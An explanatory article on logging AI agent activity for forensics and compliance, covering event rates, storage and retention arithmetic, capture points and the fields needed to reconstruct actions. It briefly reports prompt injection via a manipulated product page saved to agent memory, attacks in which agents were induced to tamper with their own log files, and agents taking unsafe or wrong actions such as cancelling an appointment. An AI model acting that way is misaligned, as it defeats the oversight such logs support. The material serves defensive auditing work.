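# Logging AI agent activity at high volume for forensics and compliance: event rates, retention and search speed

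## What agent logs record and who needs them

Agent logging means recording what an AI agent does so that people can later establish what happened and why. An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) decide what to do next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Tools are programs that the model can request by name, with arguments, to do things such as search the web, query a database or make a payment.

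An AI agent runs in a loop. Software around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions, any relevant memory and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt. The model replies, often with a request for a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again, until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its limit. A step is one model call and the action that follows it. Agents on long tasks make thousands of tool calls over hours or days (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026, *Agent Flight Recorder*), and each call can leave a record.

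### One refund, event by event

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, and an agent handles the message. The shop lets the agent refund up to $50 by itself. A reasonably thorough log would then hold these entries, in order:

1. The customer's message arrives.
2. Model call: the model requests the order record.
3. Tool call: the order database returns it.
4. Model call: the model requests the refund policy.
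5. Tool call: the policy store returns the text.
6. Model call: the model requests a $60 refund.
7. Permission check: the amount exceeds the limit, so the software holds the request.
8. Approval: an employee allows it.
9. Tool call: the payment service issues the refund.
10. Model call: the model writes a reply.
11. The software sends the reply to the customer.

That makes four steps and eleven events, where an event is one timestamped record of something the agent or its surroundings did. Eleven is a low count, because Pirch and colleagues also consider it worth logging rejected incoming messages, the construction of each prompt, access to credentials, changes to the agent's memory and network requests.

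Several of these events take time, and it helps to know how long each took and on whose behalf it ran. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such records, and its *Traces* documentation defines a span as the record of one unit of work, with a start and an end. Each span carries its own ID, the ID of the span above it (its parent) and a trace ID. The refund would have one root span for the whole task and a child span for each model call and tool call. All spans with the same trace ID form a trace, and their parent IDs arrange them in a tree. If the shop runs a job the next day to confirm that the money arrived, that job gets its own trace, and a link can connect it to the first.

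A transcript is the full text of a run: prompts, outputs and tool results. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, stress that the software should keep it outside the prompt. The prompt is a poor substitute because agent software condenses older messages when the prompt grows too long. On one test suite they cite, the condensing methods preserved on average 17% of the constraints that users had set. People disagree about whether a transcript should include the model's reasoning. Some guidance calls for developers to log it, including the plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder because reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

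Agent logs can also be divided into metadata and content. Metadata shows, for example, that a particular agent called the payment service at 14:03 about a particular order, while content includes the customer's complaint and the agent's reply. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a set of standard field names that was still under development in April 2026, recommends fields such as token counts (a token is a word or piece of a word), but makes prompts and outputs opt-in and warns that they probably contain personal data. A team that turns on standard tracing with default settings will therefore have metadata but no transcript, and may not notice until it needs one.

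### Who reads the log

Engineers debugging a failure are the most frequent readers of agent logs. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) prints the log of a failed refund handled by several agents in a row. A planning agent splits up the request. A policy agent finds the customer eligible for a refund of 1,299 because the product is defective. Three milliseconds later, a warning notes that the policy agent's output has a field called "reason" where the next agent expects a refund reason code. The refund service then rejects the request because the code is missing. The whole sequence takes 670 milliseconds. An engineer who searched only for errors would find the last line and blame the agent that called the refund service, although the fault lies two lines up. The shared trace ID makes the earlier lines easy to find.

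This engineer doesn't need a trace of every refund. If the shop samples its traces, keeping one in a hundred, and the fault affects a thousand refunds a day, the engineer will have about ten examples by evening, which is plenty. Last month's traces hardly matter because the code has changed since.

An investigator, by contrast, needs the record of one particular run, because somebody has lost money or data. With the same sampling, there is a 99% chance that the run's trace no longer exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the unit of harm is a sequence of actions, so a few surviving events are not enough. When a coding agent deletes a production database, the people reviewing the incident have to know what command ran, which automatic check evaluated it and whether a human approved it. After an automated bank transfer, according to *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), an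 investigator may need to establish what the agent submitted, where the destination account had appeared beforehand and which record the agent cited. Each finding has to be traceable to preserved evidence, and the agent's own explanation is evidence of little more than what the agent said.

A system's final state can't replace a record of how it got there either. Wang and colleagues ran 96 trials of small business workflows, such as updating the correct one of two orders, and planted a fault in most of them. With a repair routine that ran after failures, the final state was correct in 99% of trials, but half of the trials still included an unsafe operation, such as a change to the wrong customer's order.

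Harm can also occur long after its cause. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the page's hidden instructions to its memory and later acted on them on other websites. An investigator who starts from the later action has to trace it back to the page visit, which happened in a different session and perhaps months earlier. Sometimes the agents are the intruders, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

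Auditors and regulators check whether a company followed a given rule. They need certain defined records, kept for a set period, which the law specifies in some sectors. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out what this requires of a log. If a rule says that refunds above $50 need prior approval, a check of the log can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that there is no way to tell. The third outcome follows whenever the log lacks a field that the rule depends on, such as approvals, no matter how many other events it records. Existing logs have such gaps. Shah and Kathrotia report a study in which researchers replayed saved agent runs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for rules about the order of events the checker could do little more than flag risky kinds of action.

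Investigators and auditors both depend on auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during the run and after it. Developers build the logging, and the companies that deploy an agent configure and protect it. Where several agents cooperate, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their audit trails linked. Nian and colleagues treat auditability as a precondition of accountability, which they define as the ability to determine whether a system complied and who was responsible if it didn't. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, asked in a February concept paper how to audit agents and make their actions non-repudiable, so that the responsible party can't credibly deny them later. In May, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents. CISA (2026), the US agency among them, listed accountability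 gaps as one of the risks in its announcement.

### Why agents strain ordinary logging

Logging an agent differs from logging conventional software partly because an agent chooses its actions at run time. A programmer who writes a conventional refund system knows every action it can take and can put a log statement next to each. An agent may get its abilities from "skills", which are mostly written descriptions of how to reach a goal. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and other content in the prompt.

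Ordinary logs also record whether an operation ran, but agents mostly fail in other ways. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a patient tells a medical scheduling agent to keep an appointment until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no new slot, yet every tool call returns a success code. In another, an expenses agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every span in the trace completes normally. Neither trace contains an error, so both could be lost under the otherwise sensible policy of reducing log volume by keeping all traces with errors and only a sample of the rest.

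It can also be hard to tell whether an agent or its user took an action. Agents of the kind Pirch and colleagues study hold their users' account credentials so they can read mail or place orders on a user's behalf. The mail server's log may then show only the user's account. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the NIST project would look at logging that traces an action to the agent's own identity, and then to the human who delegated the permission.

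Delegation makes responsibility harder to trace. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A hands a task to agent B, which runs a third-party skill, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task, so responsibility appears to stop at B. If A and B belong to different companies, each company may have only half the trail and a motive to doubt the other's records.

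Finally, an agent may be able to write to its own log. Most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues surveyed keep a plain log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. They also tested four popular open-source agents, with three attempts per attack. In three of the four, an attacker who could only send messages got the agent to tamper with the log file. One of those three was IronClaw, whose developers had made security their main selling point. Four agents on default settings is a small sample, and all four run on machines their users control, so the result is weak evidence about agents hosted by a large vendor. It is still enough to justify Shah and Kathrotia's rule that the audit log should be kept in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

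A protected store secures a log's integrity but not its completeness, which is the share of relevant events that the system captured, wrote and still holds when someone searches for them. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but not that all events reach it.

### How much there is to keep, and how long it takes to search

Completeness would be easy if storage were free. What it takes comes down to one relation:

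stored volume = events per second × bytes per event × retention time

Retention time is how long, in seconds, the operator keeps a record before deleting it. The relation gives the volume once the system has run for at least that long, when old records are deleted as fast as new ones arrive.

A hypothetical system that writes 1,000 events per second, each with 1,000 bytes of metadata, produces 86.4 gigabytes a day. Keeping that metadata takes 2.6 terabytes for 30 days or 31.5 terabytes for a year. Adding 20,000 bytes of prompt and output text to each event raises the total for a year to about 660 terabytes. Different kinds of records can have different retention times, and the total storage is then the sum of what each kind needs. Keeping the metadata for a year and the text for 30 days takes about 83 terabytes.

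The three factors multiply, and each group of readers affects them differently. Engineers can work from a sample, which reduces the number of events. Auditors' rules tend to set the retention time. Investigators' needs cost the most to meet, because they want content as well as metadata for every run, including runs from before anyone knew there was something to investigate. Where regulation forbids dropping data, OpenTelemetry advises against sampling unless the operator can route the unsampled data to low-cost storage.

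Volume also increases query latency, the time between querying the logs and getting the answer. A program that reads one gigabyte per second needs almost nine hours to read the 31.5 terabytes. However, how the logs are organised can matter more than their volume. If the system files its records by day and the investigator knows the day, the program reads 86.4 gigabytes and finishes in under a minute and a half. With an index of trace IDs, it can go almost directly to the eleven events of one refund. But that index doesn't help an investigator find every agent that touched a certain bank account, and each additional index takes more storage and processing.

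The way logs are organised also affects the accuracy of search results. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched simulated agent logs for the decisions of automatic safety checks. A query on structured fields returned only relevant records, while about one in 77 hits from a plain text search was relevant. When they used plain text search to find records of one agent delegating to another, about one hit in 13 was relevant.

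Operators usually split logs by age. Recent records stay in hot storage, which costs more but can be searched immediately. Older records move to cold storage, which is cheaper but slow to search, or requires someone to restore the records to a faster system first. An investigator looking into an event from months ago will often need records in cold storage, and may have to wait for a restore before searching them.

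## How many events agents generate

Stored volume depends first of all on events per second, a number that operators seldom publish. An operator can estimate it from three others:

events per second = active agents × steps per second per agent × events per step

The arithmetic is trivial, but each factor is easy to get wrong by five times or more.

### Active agents, steps and events per step

An agent is active while it calls a model or runs a tool. Counting open sessions greatly overestimates the number of active agents, because most open sessions are waiting for a person. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examines how much server memory these waiting sessions use at Microsoft. One of its traces covers Deep Research, an agent that answers a question through a long series of model calls and searches. At the peak, 11,358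 Deep Research sessions were live, meaning that they had made their first model call but not their last. In the busiest hour, Deep Research made about 176,000 model calls, or 49 a second. If the two peaks coincided, each live session called a model about once every four minutes on average. Assuming that every live session was an active agent calling a model every five seconds would give an estimate of about 2,300 calls a second, roughly 46 times the actual rate.

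Coding agents also spend most of their time waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed one day of production traces covering 35,037 coding sessions. The median session ran models or tools for 20% of its lifetime.

Steps per second has to be calculated from the mean time per step, because the median hardly reflects rare, long waits. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median time per step was 4.9 seconds for the model and 0.1 seconds for tools, but the means were 11.5 and 16.8 seconds, or about 28 seconds per step in total. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took up 85% of all tool time. If an agent takes nine five-second steps and then waits four minutes for a test suite, it completes ten steps in 285 seconds, a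 mean of 28.5 seconds per step.

A step that uses a tool leaves at least two events, the model call and the tool call. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counted 760.5 million model calls and 774.7 million tool calls in a one-week sample from the coding agent GitHub Copilot, so one of each per step is a fair minimum. The kettle refund had eleven events in four steps, or 2.75 per step. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) published the logs of GitHub's cloud coding agents on public repositories, with 75.6 million entries for 28.5 million tool calls, or 2.7 entries per tool call. The two figures are close partly by luck, because an entry in those logs is a message or a chunk of model output.

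Agents generate more events when logging is more thorough and when software coordinates several of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five applications in which agents pass work to each other in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, and a typical run produced between tens and a few hundred spans. A representative run of an assistant that turns questions into database queries produced 64. Some of those spans only group other spans and record no action themselves.

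These counts exclude operating-system events, which could outnumber all the others. A build starts many processes and opens many files, and a recorder at the operating-system level can log each one. About 22% of the tool calls in the Copilot sample ran a terminal command or a build. If each of those caused 100 operating-system events (a number chosen for illustration), they would add an average of 22 events per tool call.

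### The reference fleet

The worked examples from here on all assume the same fleet, the reference fleet. It has 10,000 active agents. Each takes one step every five seconds, each step produces five events, and each event holds 1 KB (1,000 bytes) of metadata. This gives:

10,000 agents × 0.2 steps per second × 5 events per step = 10,000 events per second

10,000 events per second × 1 KB = 10 MB per second = 864 GB a day, or about 315 TB a year

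These round numbers are for a very busy fleet, with all 10,000 agents working day and night without waiting for anyone. The five-second step matches the median that Zhu and colleagues measured, not the mean. With a step every 28 seconds, the agents would produce about 1,800 events per second. If they kept the five-second steps but the operator also logged the operating-system events from the example above, they would produce 54,000 events per second.

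### What operators have measured

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the search software company logged the coding agent Cursor's actions on employees' computers, using a small script that Cursor runs at each action. In the first two months after a rollout in May, the company logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. Over 60 days, that averages about 2.5 events per second for the whole company, or about 200 per machine per day.

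Both averages are approximate. The rollout was gradual, partly because Cursor doesn't run the script until the user restarts it. The script logged nearly a million events in the first week after the company-wide push, compared with an average of 1.5 million a week over the two months, so a machine that logged throughout probably produced more than 200 a day. There are also more events than actions, because a shell command triggers the script once before it runs and once after, and any successful tool call triggers it again, so one command can leave three records. The script doesn't record model calls. Nights and weekends also lower the average rate. If all the events had fallen within eight-hour working days, the rate during those hours would have been about 10 per second.

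The largest published traces are about a thousand times busier. Deep Research made 17.0 million model calls in eight days, averaging 25 per second. Enterprise Chat, another Microsoft trace that Arya and colleagues studied, comes from a chat assistant that also uses tools but returns to the user sooner. It made 104 million model calls in 24 hours, or 1,200 per second. The Copilot sample has 2,540 model and tool calls per second from 3.2 million users. Copilot's full rate must be higher, because the sample covers only part of its US traffic.

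| Source | Deployment | Unit | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | Cursor on 1,100 machines | script events | 2.5 |
| Arya and colleagues | Deep Research | model calls | 25 |
| Arya and colleagues | Enterprise Chat | model calls | 1,200 |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, US sample | model and tool calls | 2,540 |
| Assumption | Reference fleet | events | 10,000 |

The measured rates span three orders of magnitude, and much of that range comes from differences in operator size. Per user, the order reverses, with about 240 events a day at Elastic and 69 calls a day for Copilot, where the median user opened only two sessions in the week. The table's rows also use different units, so a ratio between two of them is only a rough guide.

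The reference fleet has the highest rate of model calls because its 10,000 agents run without pause. They make 2,000 calls per second, while the 3.2 million people in the Copilot sample generated about 1,260.

Vendors often give round numbers without stating their basis. A figure for events per day is of little use without the number of agents, the period and a definition of an event. Elastic's figure is more useful because it comes with the number of machines and users and an approximate period. However, the title refers to tool calls, while the 13 million are script events, which also include session starts and ends.

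### Peaks

The average rate determines how much storage a log needs, but the logging system has to accept events at the peak rate. In its busiest hour, Deep Research made model calls at twice its eight-day average rate. At that ratio, the reference fleet would peak at 20,000 events per second. Liu and colleagues report that Copilot's daytime traffic reached four to five times the baseline, but their baseline was the first hour of the week, so the peak was probably a smaller multiple of the average. Hourly figures average out bursts that last seconds or minutes.

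Some bursts come from failures. In 9% of Copilot turns (a turn is one user request and everything the agent does in response), tools failed and the agent kept retrying. The median such turn had 36 model calls, compared with 4.5 for turns in general. If a tool shared by many agents fails, they could all start retrying at once, and log traffic would jump just as engineers need the logs. Parallel tool calls are a smaller concern because Copilot made 93% of its tool requests one at a time, although the largest batch contained 108.

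Agent activity may also drop less outside working hours than office routines suggest. *TraceDance* (2026) analyzes recorded sessions of Claude Code and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Users wrote 75% of the input messages in the Claude Code sessions but only 31% in the OpenClaw sessions. Software generated the rest, including scheduled "heartbeat" messages that prompt the agent even when no one is using it.

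### Events per task

Many operators know how many tasks their agents handle but not how many agents are active at a given moment. They can instead estimate event volume by multiplying tasks per day by events per task. A shop with 20,000 refunds a day and eleven events per refund logs 220,000 events a day, again about 2.5 per second.

Published traces mostly count calls per session:

| Source | Sessions | Unit | Median | Mean | Upper tail |
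|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | model calls | 15 | 40.6 | 100.5 (90th percentile) |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | tool calls | 13 | 43.6 | 111.4 (90th percentile) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | tool calls | 25 | 101.4 | 1,438 (99th percentile) |
| Arya and colleagues | Deep Research | model calls | 13 | 24.6 | 160 (99th percentile) |
| Arya and colleagues | Enterprise Chat | model calls | 3 | – | 52 (99th percentile) |
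| Richards and colleagues | GitHub cloud agents | tool calls | – | 45.6 | – |
| *TraceDance* | Claude Code | tool calls | – | 52.4 | – |
| *TraceDance* | OpenClaw | tool calls | – | 22.2 | – |

The median for Enterprise Chat is 333 in the Microsoft paper's abstract but 3 in its text and data table. The table above omits the paper's coding agent, which has a median of 14 events per session, because that trace counts tool runs and other session events, not model calls.

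Studies also differ in what they count as a "session". Richards and colleagues count one execution of the agent, while the developers in Zhu and colleagues' study sometimes left a conversation open for days. This probably explains part of the gap between 45.6 and 101.4 tool calls. Controlled tests avoid the problem by counting single requests. Chang and colleagues sent 4,641 benchmark requests to ten agent applications, which averaged 14 model calls and 25 tool calls per request.

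Where the table gives both the mean and the median, the mean is two to four times the median, so an operator who estimates storage from the median session will buy too little. The longest sessions matter more to investigators. A session with 1,438 tool calls would leave about 6,000 events to review, assuming 1.2 tool calls and five events per step.

### Why content outweighs metadata

The reference fleet's 864 GB a day is only metadata, for which a kilobyte per event is plausible. Zhang and colleagues print one span from an agent that was writing a book chapter. It has 13,802 characters, and 12,012 of them are the agent's output. They condensed the span into a 245-character line that keeps its ID, type, duration and output size, and the first few words of the output.

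Logging content greatly increases the total volume. Models don't retain earlier calls, so each call must include the whole context (the prompt built up so far). Suppose each of the fleet's 2,000 model calls per second carries 400 KB of context, about 100,000 tokens at a rough four bytes per token. Logging every context in full then produces 800 MB per second, or 69 TB a day, which is 80 times the volume of the metadata.

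A context of 400 KB is large but not unusual. The median Copilot prompt had 68,000 tokens, or about 270 KB. In the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, the median model call reread 119,000 tokens of earlier context, or about 480 KB. The sessions in *TraceDance* were smaller, ending with an average of 62,000 tokens for Claude Code and 43,000 for OpenClaw. Liu and colleagues give two totals for Copilot, 95 trillion tokens in their abstract and 44.9 trillion prompt tokens in their data table, so the average prompt was either 125,000 or 59,000 tokens, depending on which total is right.

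Model output is small by comparison. The median Copilot call produced 247 tokens, about a kilobyte. Chang and colleagues describe a coding session in which the model processed 166,721 tokens of context at step 261 and produced 151 tokens.

The cause is repetition. Suppose each step adds d tokens to the context, so that at step k the model receives k·d tokens. A logger that stores the whole context at each of n steps stores

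d + 2d + 3d + … + nd = d·n(n+1)/2 tokens

If each of an agent's n calls adds d tokens to its context, a logger that saves the full context at every call stores d·n(n+1)/2 tokens. That is (n+1)/2 times the d·n tokens it would store by saving each new piece of text once, and doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples it. In Deep Research, the median context grew from 9,764 tokens at the first call to 68,118 at the thirtieth, or about 2,000 tokens per call. At that rate, 100 calls produce 200,000 tokens of new text (about 0.8 MB), while the repeated contexts total 10.1 million tokens (about 40 MB).

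In practice, the context already contains the standing instructions and tool descriptions at the first step, so a logger that stores full contexts stores these n times as well. The software also condenses long prompts, which limits how large the context can grow. In the median case, this removed 73% of a Copilot prompt. In a very long session, the log's growth therefore changes from quadratic to linear, but it remains fast because every step still adds a large context.

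The repetition is still large in real use. Across all of Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the models received 54.9 billion input tokens, of which 2.34 billion were newly appended, a ratio of 23 to 1. The true ratio is higher, because the appended tokens include old text that the provider had to reprocess after its cached copy expired. For the reference fleet, 2,000 new tokens per step would produce about 1.4 TB of new text a day, compared with 69 TB for full contexts. Logs without repeated contexts can be compact. For the GitHub logs, Richards and colleagues stored each message once, in a file format that normally compresses its data, and needed about 830 bytes per entry and 99 KB per session, including prompts and tool results.

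*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents built with common software frameworks leave on disk. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times. With LangGraph, a framework that saves the full message history at every step, this left 323 MB. The formula with d = 2 KB gives only 40 MB, presumably because each round adds more than the file itself and the framework saves more than one copy of the history per round. Across three frameworks that save the full history, storage grew with the number of rounds raised to a power between 1.74 and 1.95, a little below the formula's 2. A framework that appended each message once did not build up these repeated copies.

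The amount of data saved from a task depends on the recording software as well as the agent. When Yu and colleagues replayed the same run through seven frameworks, the size of the saved data varied by a factor of 6.7. They also compared the run records that 108 teams and systems had published for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The average record per problem ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB, a factor of about 1,600. Systems with longer records didn't solve detectably more problems.

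They also had access to one production system, an agent that prepares price quotes for a supply-chain company. Its tasks left a median of 715 KB of data each, with a 90th percentile of 81.4 MB. The sample has only eight tasks, so the 90th percentile depends on the largest one or two. The store held 442 MB, or 55 MB per task, so an operator who planned around the median would have underestimated storage by a factor of 77. They also broke down the data from one quoting task, which left 131 MB. The framework's traces, logs and history took up 79 MB and the finished documents 2.6 MB, and most of the rest was copies of input files. The task made 184 model calls, so the framework stored about 430 KB of traces, logs and history per call.

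## Where events are captured and what each record holds

An agent's action passes through several systems, and an operator can record it in any of them. In the kettle refund, the model provider receives the prompt and returns a request for a refund. The agent program forwards that request, perhaps through a gateway, and the payment service moves the money. Each of these systems is a capture point and gives a different record of the refund.

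### Six capture points

The model provider handles every prompt and reply, so it can record them even if the customer's own software logs nothing. Since October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Platform has been able to send such records as OpenTelemetry traces to the monitoring tools a customer already uses (Tom Smith, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, 2026). The feature is in public beta.

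Code inside the agent program or its framework produces the program's own traces. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, traces from GitHub Copilot show every prompt, response and tool call. A hook is a small separate program that the agent program runs at fixed points, such as before each shell command. A gateway is a server between agents and tools that forwards tool calls and can refuse them. Many of these calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

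A recorder in the operating system logs processes, file access and network connections, no matter which program causes them. On Linux it can use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of the operating system. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF instrumentation on October 30. The instrumentation collects traces, request rates and errors from running applications without changes to their source code. The system the agent acts on, such as the payment service, usually keeps its own log too.

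| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses | Who can alter or disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, replies, requests for tools, token counts | Whether a tool ran, unless a later prompt includes the result; calls to other providers | The provider; whoever controls the customer's settings |
| Agent program's tracing | Model calls, tool calls, results, links between steps | What other programs do once a tool starts them; parts of the software without tracing code | Developers; anyone who can change the program or its settings, sometimes including the agent |
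| Hooks | The events for which the agent's vendor offers a hook | All other events, often including prompts and reasoning | Users with administrator rights; the vendor, by changing the hooks |
| Gateway | Tool calls that pass through it, including refused ones | Calls that take another route; what happens inside the agent | The gateway's administrators |
| Operating system | Processes, files and connections of any program | Why something happened; whether a person or an agent caused it | Administrators of the machine |
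| System acted upon | Requests that arrived and the changes they made | Requests refused earlier; prompts; often the agent's identity | That system's administrators |

Records captured near the model contain more about why an agent acted, but records captured near the affected system are better evidence of what happened. The provider's record of the refund request would look the same if the payment service had been down. The payment service's log shows whether $60 left the account, but it may identify the requester only by a service account that all the shop's agents share.

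Recording in the operating system has the widest coverage, since it includes agents that nobody set up for logging. It is also the weakest method for identifying who acted, because security software cannot distinguish a coding agent's commands from the developer's own, as Elastic points out.

A gateway usually runs on a different machine from the agent, which makes its log harder for the agent to tamper with. It also records refused calls, which don't appear in the target system's log because they never reach that system. But an agent with a shell can often contact a service directly, using a command-line program such as curl. The gateway's log is complete only if network rules block that route.

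Tracing inside the agent program links steps best but takes the most upkeep. For each framework, engineers must find where tracing code can attach, map the framework's operations to standard fields, test the result, and repeat the work when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to hand much of this work to a team of agents. The agents propose a plan and write the code, a program checks the resulting records against the standard, and engineers review the plan and the code.

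Operators can also check one capture point against another. If the payment service lists 1,000 refunds by agents in a day and the agents' traces contain 990, ten refunds either bypassed the tracing or had their trace records lost. The comparison only works if both logs share an identifier, such as the refund number. Each additional capture point also means storing another record of the same action.

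### Elastic's hook collector

The collector behind Elastic's 13 million events is a script of about 280 lines. Cursor runs it on 13 kinds of event:

- the start and end of a session
- before and after a shell command
- before and after an MCP call
- the success or failure of any tool call
- before a file read and after a file edit
- the start and stop of a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a task)
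- the end of the agent's loop

Each time, Cursor passes the script a description of the event in JSON, a text format with named fields. Before a shell command, an MCP call, a file read or the start of a sub-agent, Cursor waits for the script to allow or deny the action. Elastic's script always allows it, and replies before accessing the disk so that a logging failure can't delay the agent. If the script crashes without replying, Cursor proceeds with the action by default. Elastic accepted the occasional missing log line because it expected developers to uninstall anything that slowed them down. Cursor can instead block an action when its hook fails, which may suit a company that would rather stop an agent than let it act unrecorded.

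The script then appends one line to that day's log file, and Elastic's collection software, which was already on the machines, sends the line to a central store. Each line records the time, user, email address, machine, agent, model, session ID and event type, and whether the agent ran in the editor, on the command line or remotely. Where they apply, it also includes the tool name, command, file path, MCP server, status and duration. The "raw" field holds the original description from Cursor.

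The first version wrote only the identity fields and the raw description, which contained all the data but nested it up to three levels deep, in positions that depended on the event type. A command could be in `raw.command` or in `raw.tool_input.command`, so anyone who searched only one of them would miss records without knowing it. Elastic moved the tool name, command, file path and MCP server to the top level, where they have the same name in every record. One short query now finds every machine where an agent read a private key file. The new MCP field also gave Elastic an inventory it had lacked of the MCP servers its staff were using. There were more than 300, and 86% of them had only one or two users.

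Elastic kept the raw description because vendors often change what their hooks report, and the raw description puts new fields in the log before anyone decides to extract them. The drawback is that the log would also include any sensitive field a vendor added.

A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script. On a Mac, the user can also change the local log file before the collection software sends it. Elastic treats it as a warning sign when a machine stays active but its events stop, and recommends checking against a separate inventory of machines with Cursor installed. Either check would reveal a removed collector, but probably not a single deleted log line.

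Another gap is that Elastic records no events when a developer on a Linux workstation signs in to Cursor with a personal account. Elastic distributes the hooks to those workstations through Cursor's management console, which reaches only company accounts. The gap may be smaller on Macs and Windows machines, where Elastic installs the hooks through device management software.

The collector also does not record prompts, model responses, file contents or reasoning, partly for privacy. If a malicious web page takes control of an agent, the log will show what the agent did next but not the page's instructions.

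Some failures during the rollout produced no error. Cursor splits the path of a hook script at spaces, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never ran. The deployment tool also reported success on machines where Cursor hadn't restarted and was sending no events. Operators setting up a collector like this should check that events arrive from each machine, not just that the installation succeeded.

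### The fields that reconstruct an action

Elastic's fields show which commands agents ran on which machine. Reconstructing the actions of agents that serve customers and delegate to each other takes more:

- **Time**, with the time zone and enough precision to put events in order. Elastic's sample record gives whole seconds, and an agent can do several things in one second.
- **Agent instance and version**, meaning which running copy acted, and with which code and instructions.
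- **Model**, including its exact version.
- **The person on whose behalf the agent acts**, and the organisation that runs it.
- **Delegation**, meaning who passed the task on and within what limits.
- **Tool and arguments**.
- **Permission decision**, with the rule that applied and the person who approved, if any.
- **Result**, including any reference number from the system acted upon.
- **Linking identifiers**: the trace ID, the event's own span ID and its parent's span ID.

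*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on when software should permit a tool call and arrives at a similar list. It includes the chain of people and agents behind the call, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the session and time, and evidence of where the content behind the call came from. It omits the call's result because permission is decided before the call runs.

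They also separate the human user from the organisation that operates the agent. A single "user" field would not be enough for the kettle refund, because the customer asked for it but the authority to grant it came from the shop's policy and an employee's approval.

Suppose the shop now splits the work, so that a support agent talks to customers and delegates refunds to a payments agent. A complete record of the refund might look like this, with illustrative field names:

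```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-30T14:03:22.418Z",
  "event": "tool_call",
  "trace_id": "t-51c8",
  "span_id": "s-14",
  "parent_span_id": "s-09",
  "agent": { "name": "payments", "version": "3.2.0", "instance": "pay-7f21" },
  "model": "example-model-2026-10",
  "requested_by": "customer-48213",
  "operator": "example-shop",
  "delegation": { "from": "support-a04c", "task": "refund order 7719", "limit_usd": 60 },
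  "tool": { "name": "payment.refund", "call_id": "c-31",
            "arguments": { "order": "7719", "amount_usd": 60 } },
  "permission": { "decision": "allow", "rule": "over-50-needs-approval",
                  "approved_by": "employee-112", "time": "2026-11-30T14:03:20.951Z" },
  "result": { "status": "success", "refund_id": "r-90417", "duration_ms": 640 }
}
```

This record takes roughly 800 bytes, close to the reference fleet's 1 KB per event. An investigator can use the refund ID to find the matching entry in the payment service's log, and the parent span ID to trace back towards the customer's message.

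### How a missing parent ID breaks the chain

With every parent ID in place, the refund belongs to a single tree:

```
trace t-51c8
s-01  support agent handles the complaint
└─ s-05  support agent hands the refund to the payments agent
   └─ s-09  payments agent runs
      └─ s-14  payment service issues $60
```

Now suppose the support agent hands over the task without its trace ID and span ID. The payments agent starts a new trace, and its first span has no parent:

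```
trace t-51c8
s-01  support agent handles the complaint
└─ s-05  support agent hands the refund to the payments agent

trace t-8e02
s-09  payments agent runs            (no parent)
└─ s-14  payment service issues $60
```

One missing parent ID, in `s-09`, has separated that record and everything below it from the first trace. No event is missing, but a search for the first trace returns a complaint and no refund, while the second trace contains a refund with no apparent cause. The delegation field is probably empty too, because its contents would have come with the same handover. An auditor can still confirm that an employee approved the refund, but an investigator who suspects that the customer's message manipulated the support agent has no direct way to get from the refund to the message.

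Here the investigator can use the order number instead. Many tasks have no such number, so the investigator can match them only by time. The reference fleet takes 2,000 steps per second. If one step in a hundred hands a task to another agent, and a task can wait up to 30 seconds before it starts, any of 600 handovers could be the missing parent. If the trace ID survives and only the parent ID is missing, the investigator can still collect all the events of the task, but may not be able to tell which of several parallel agents started which sub-agent.

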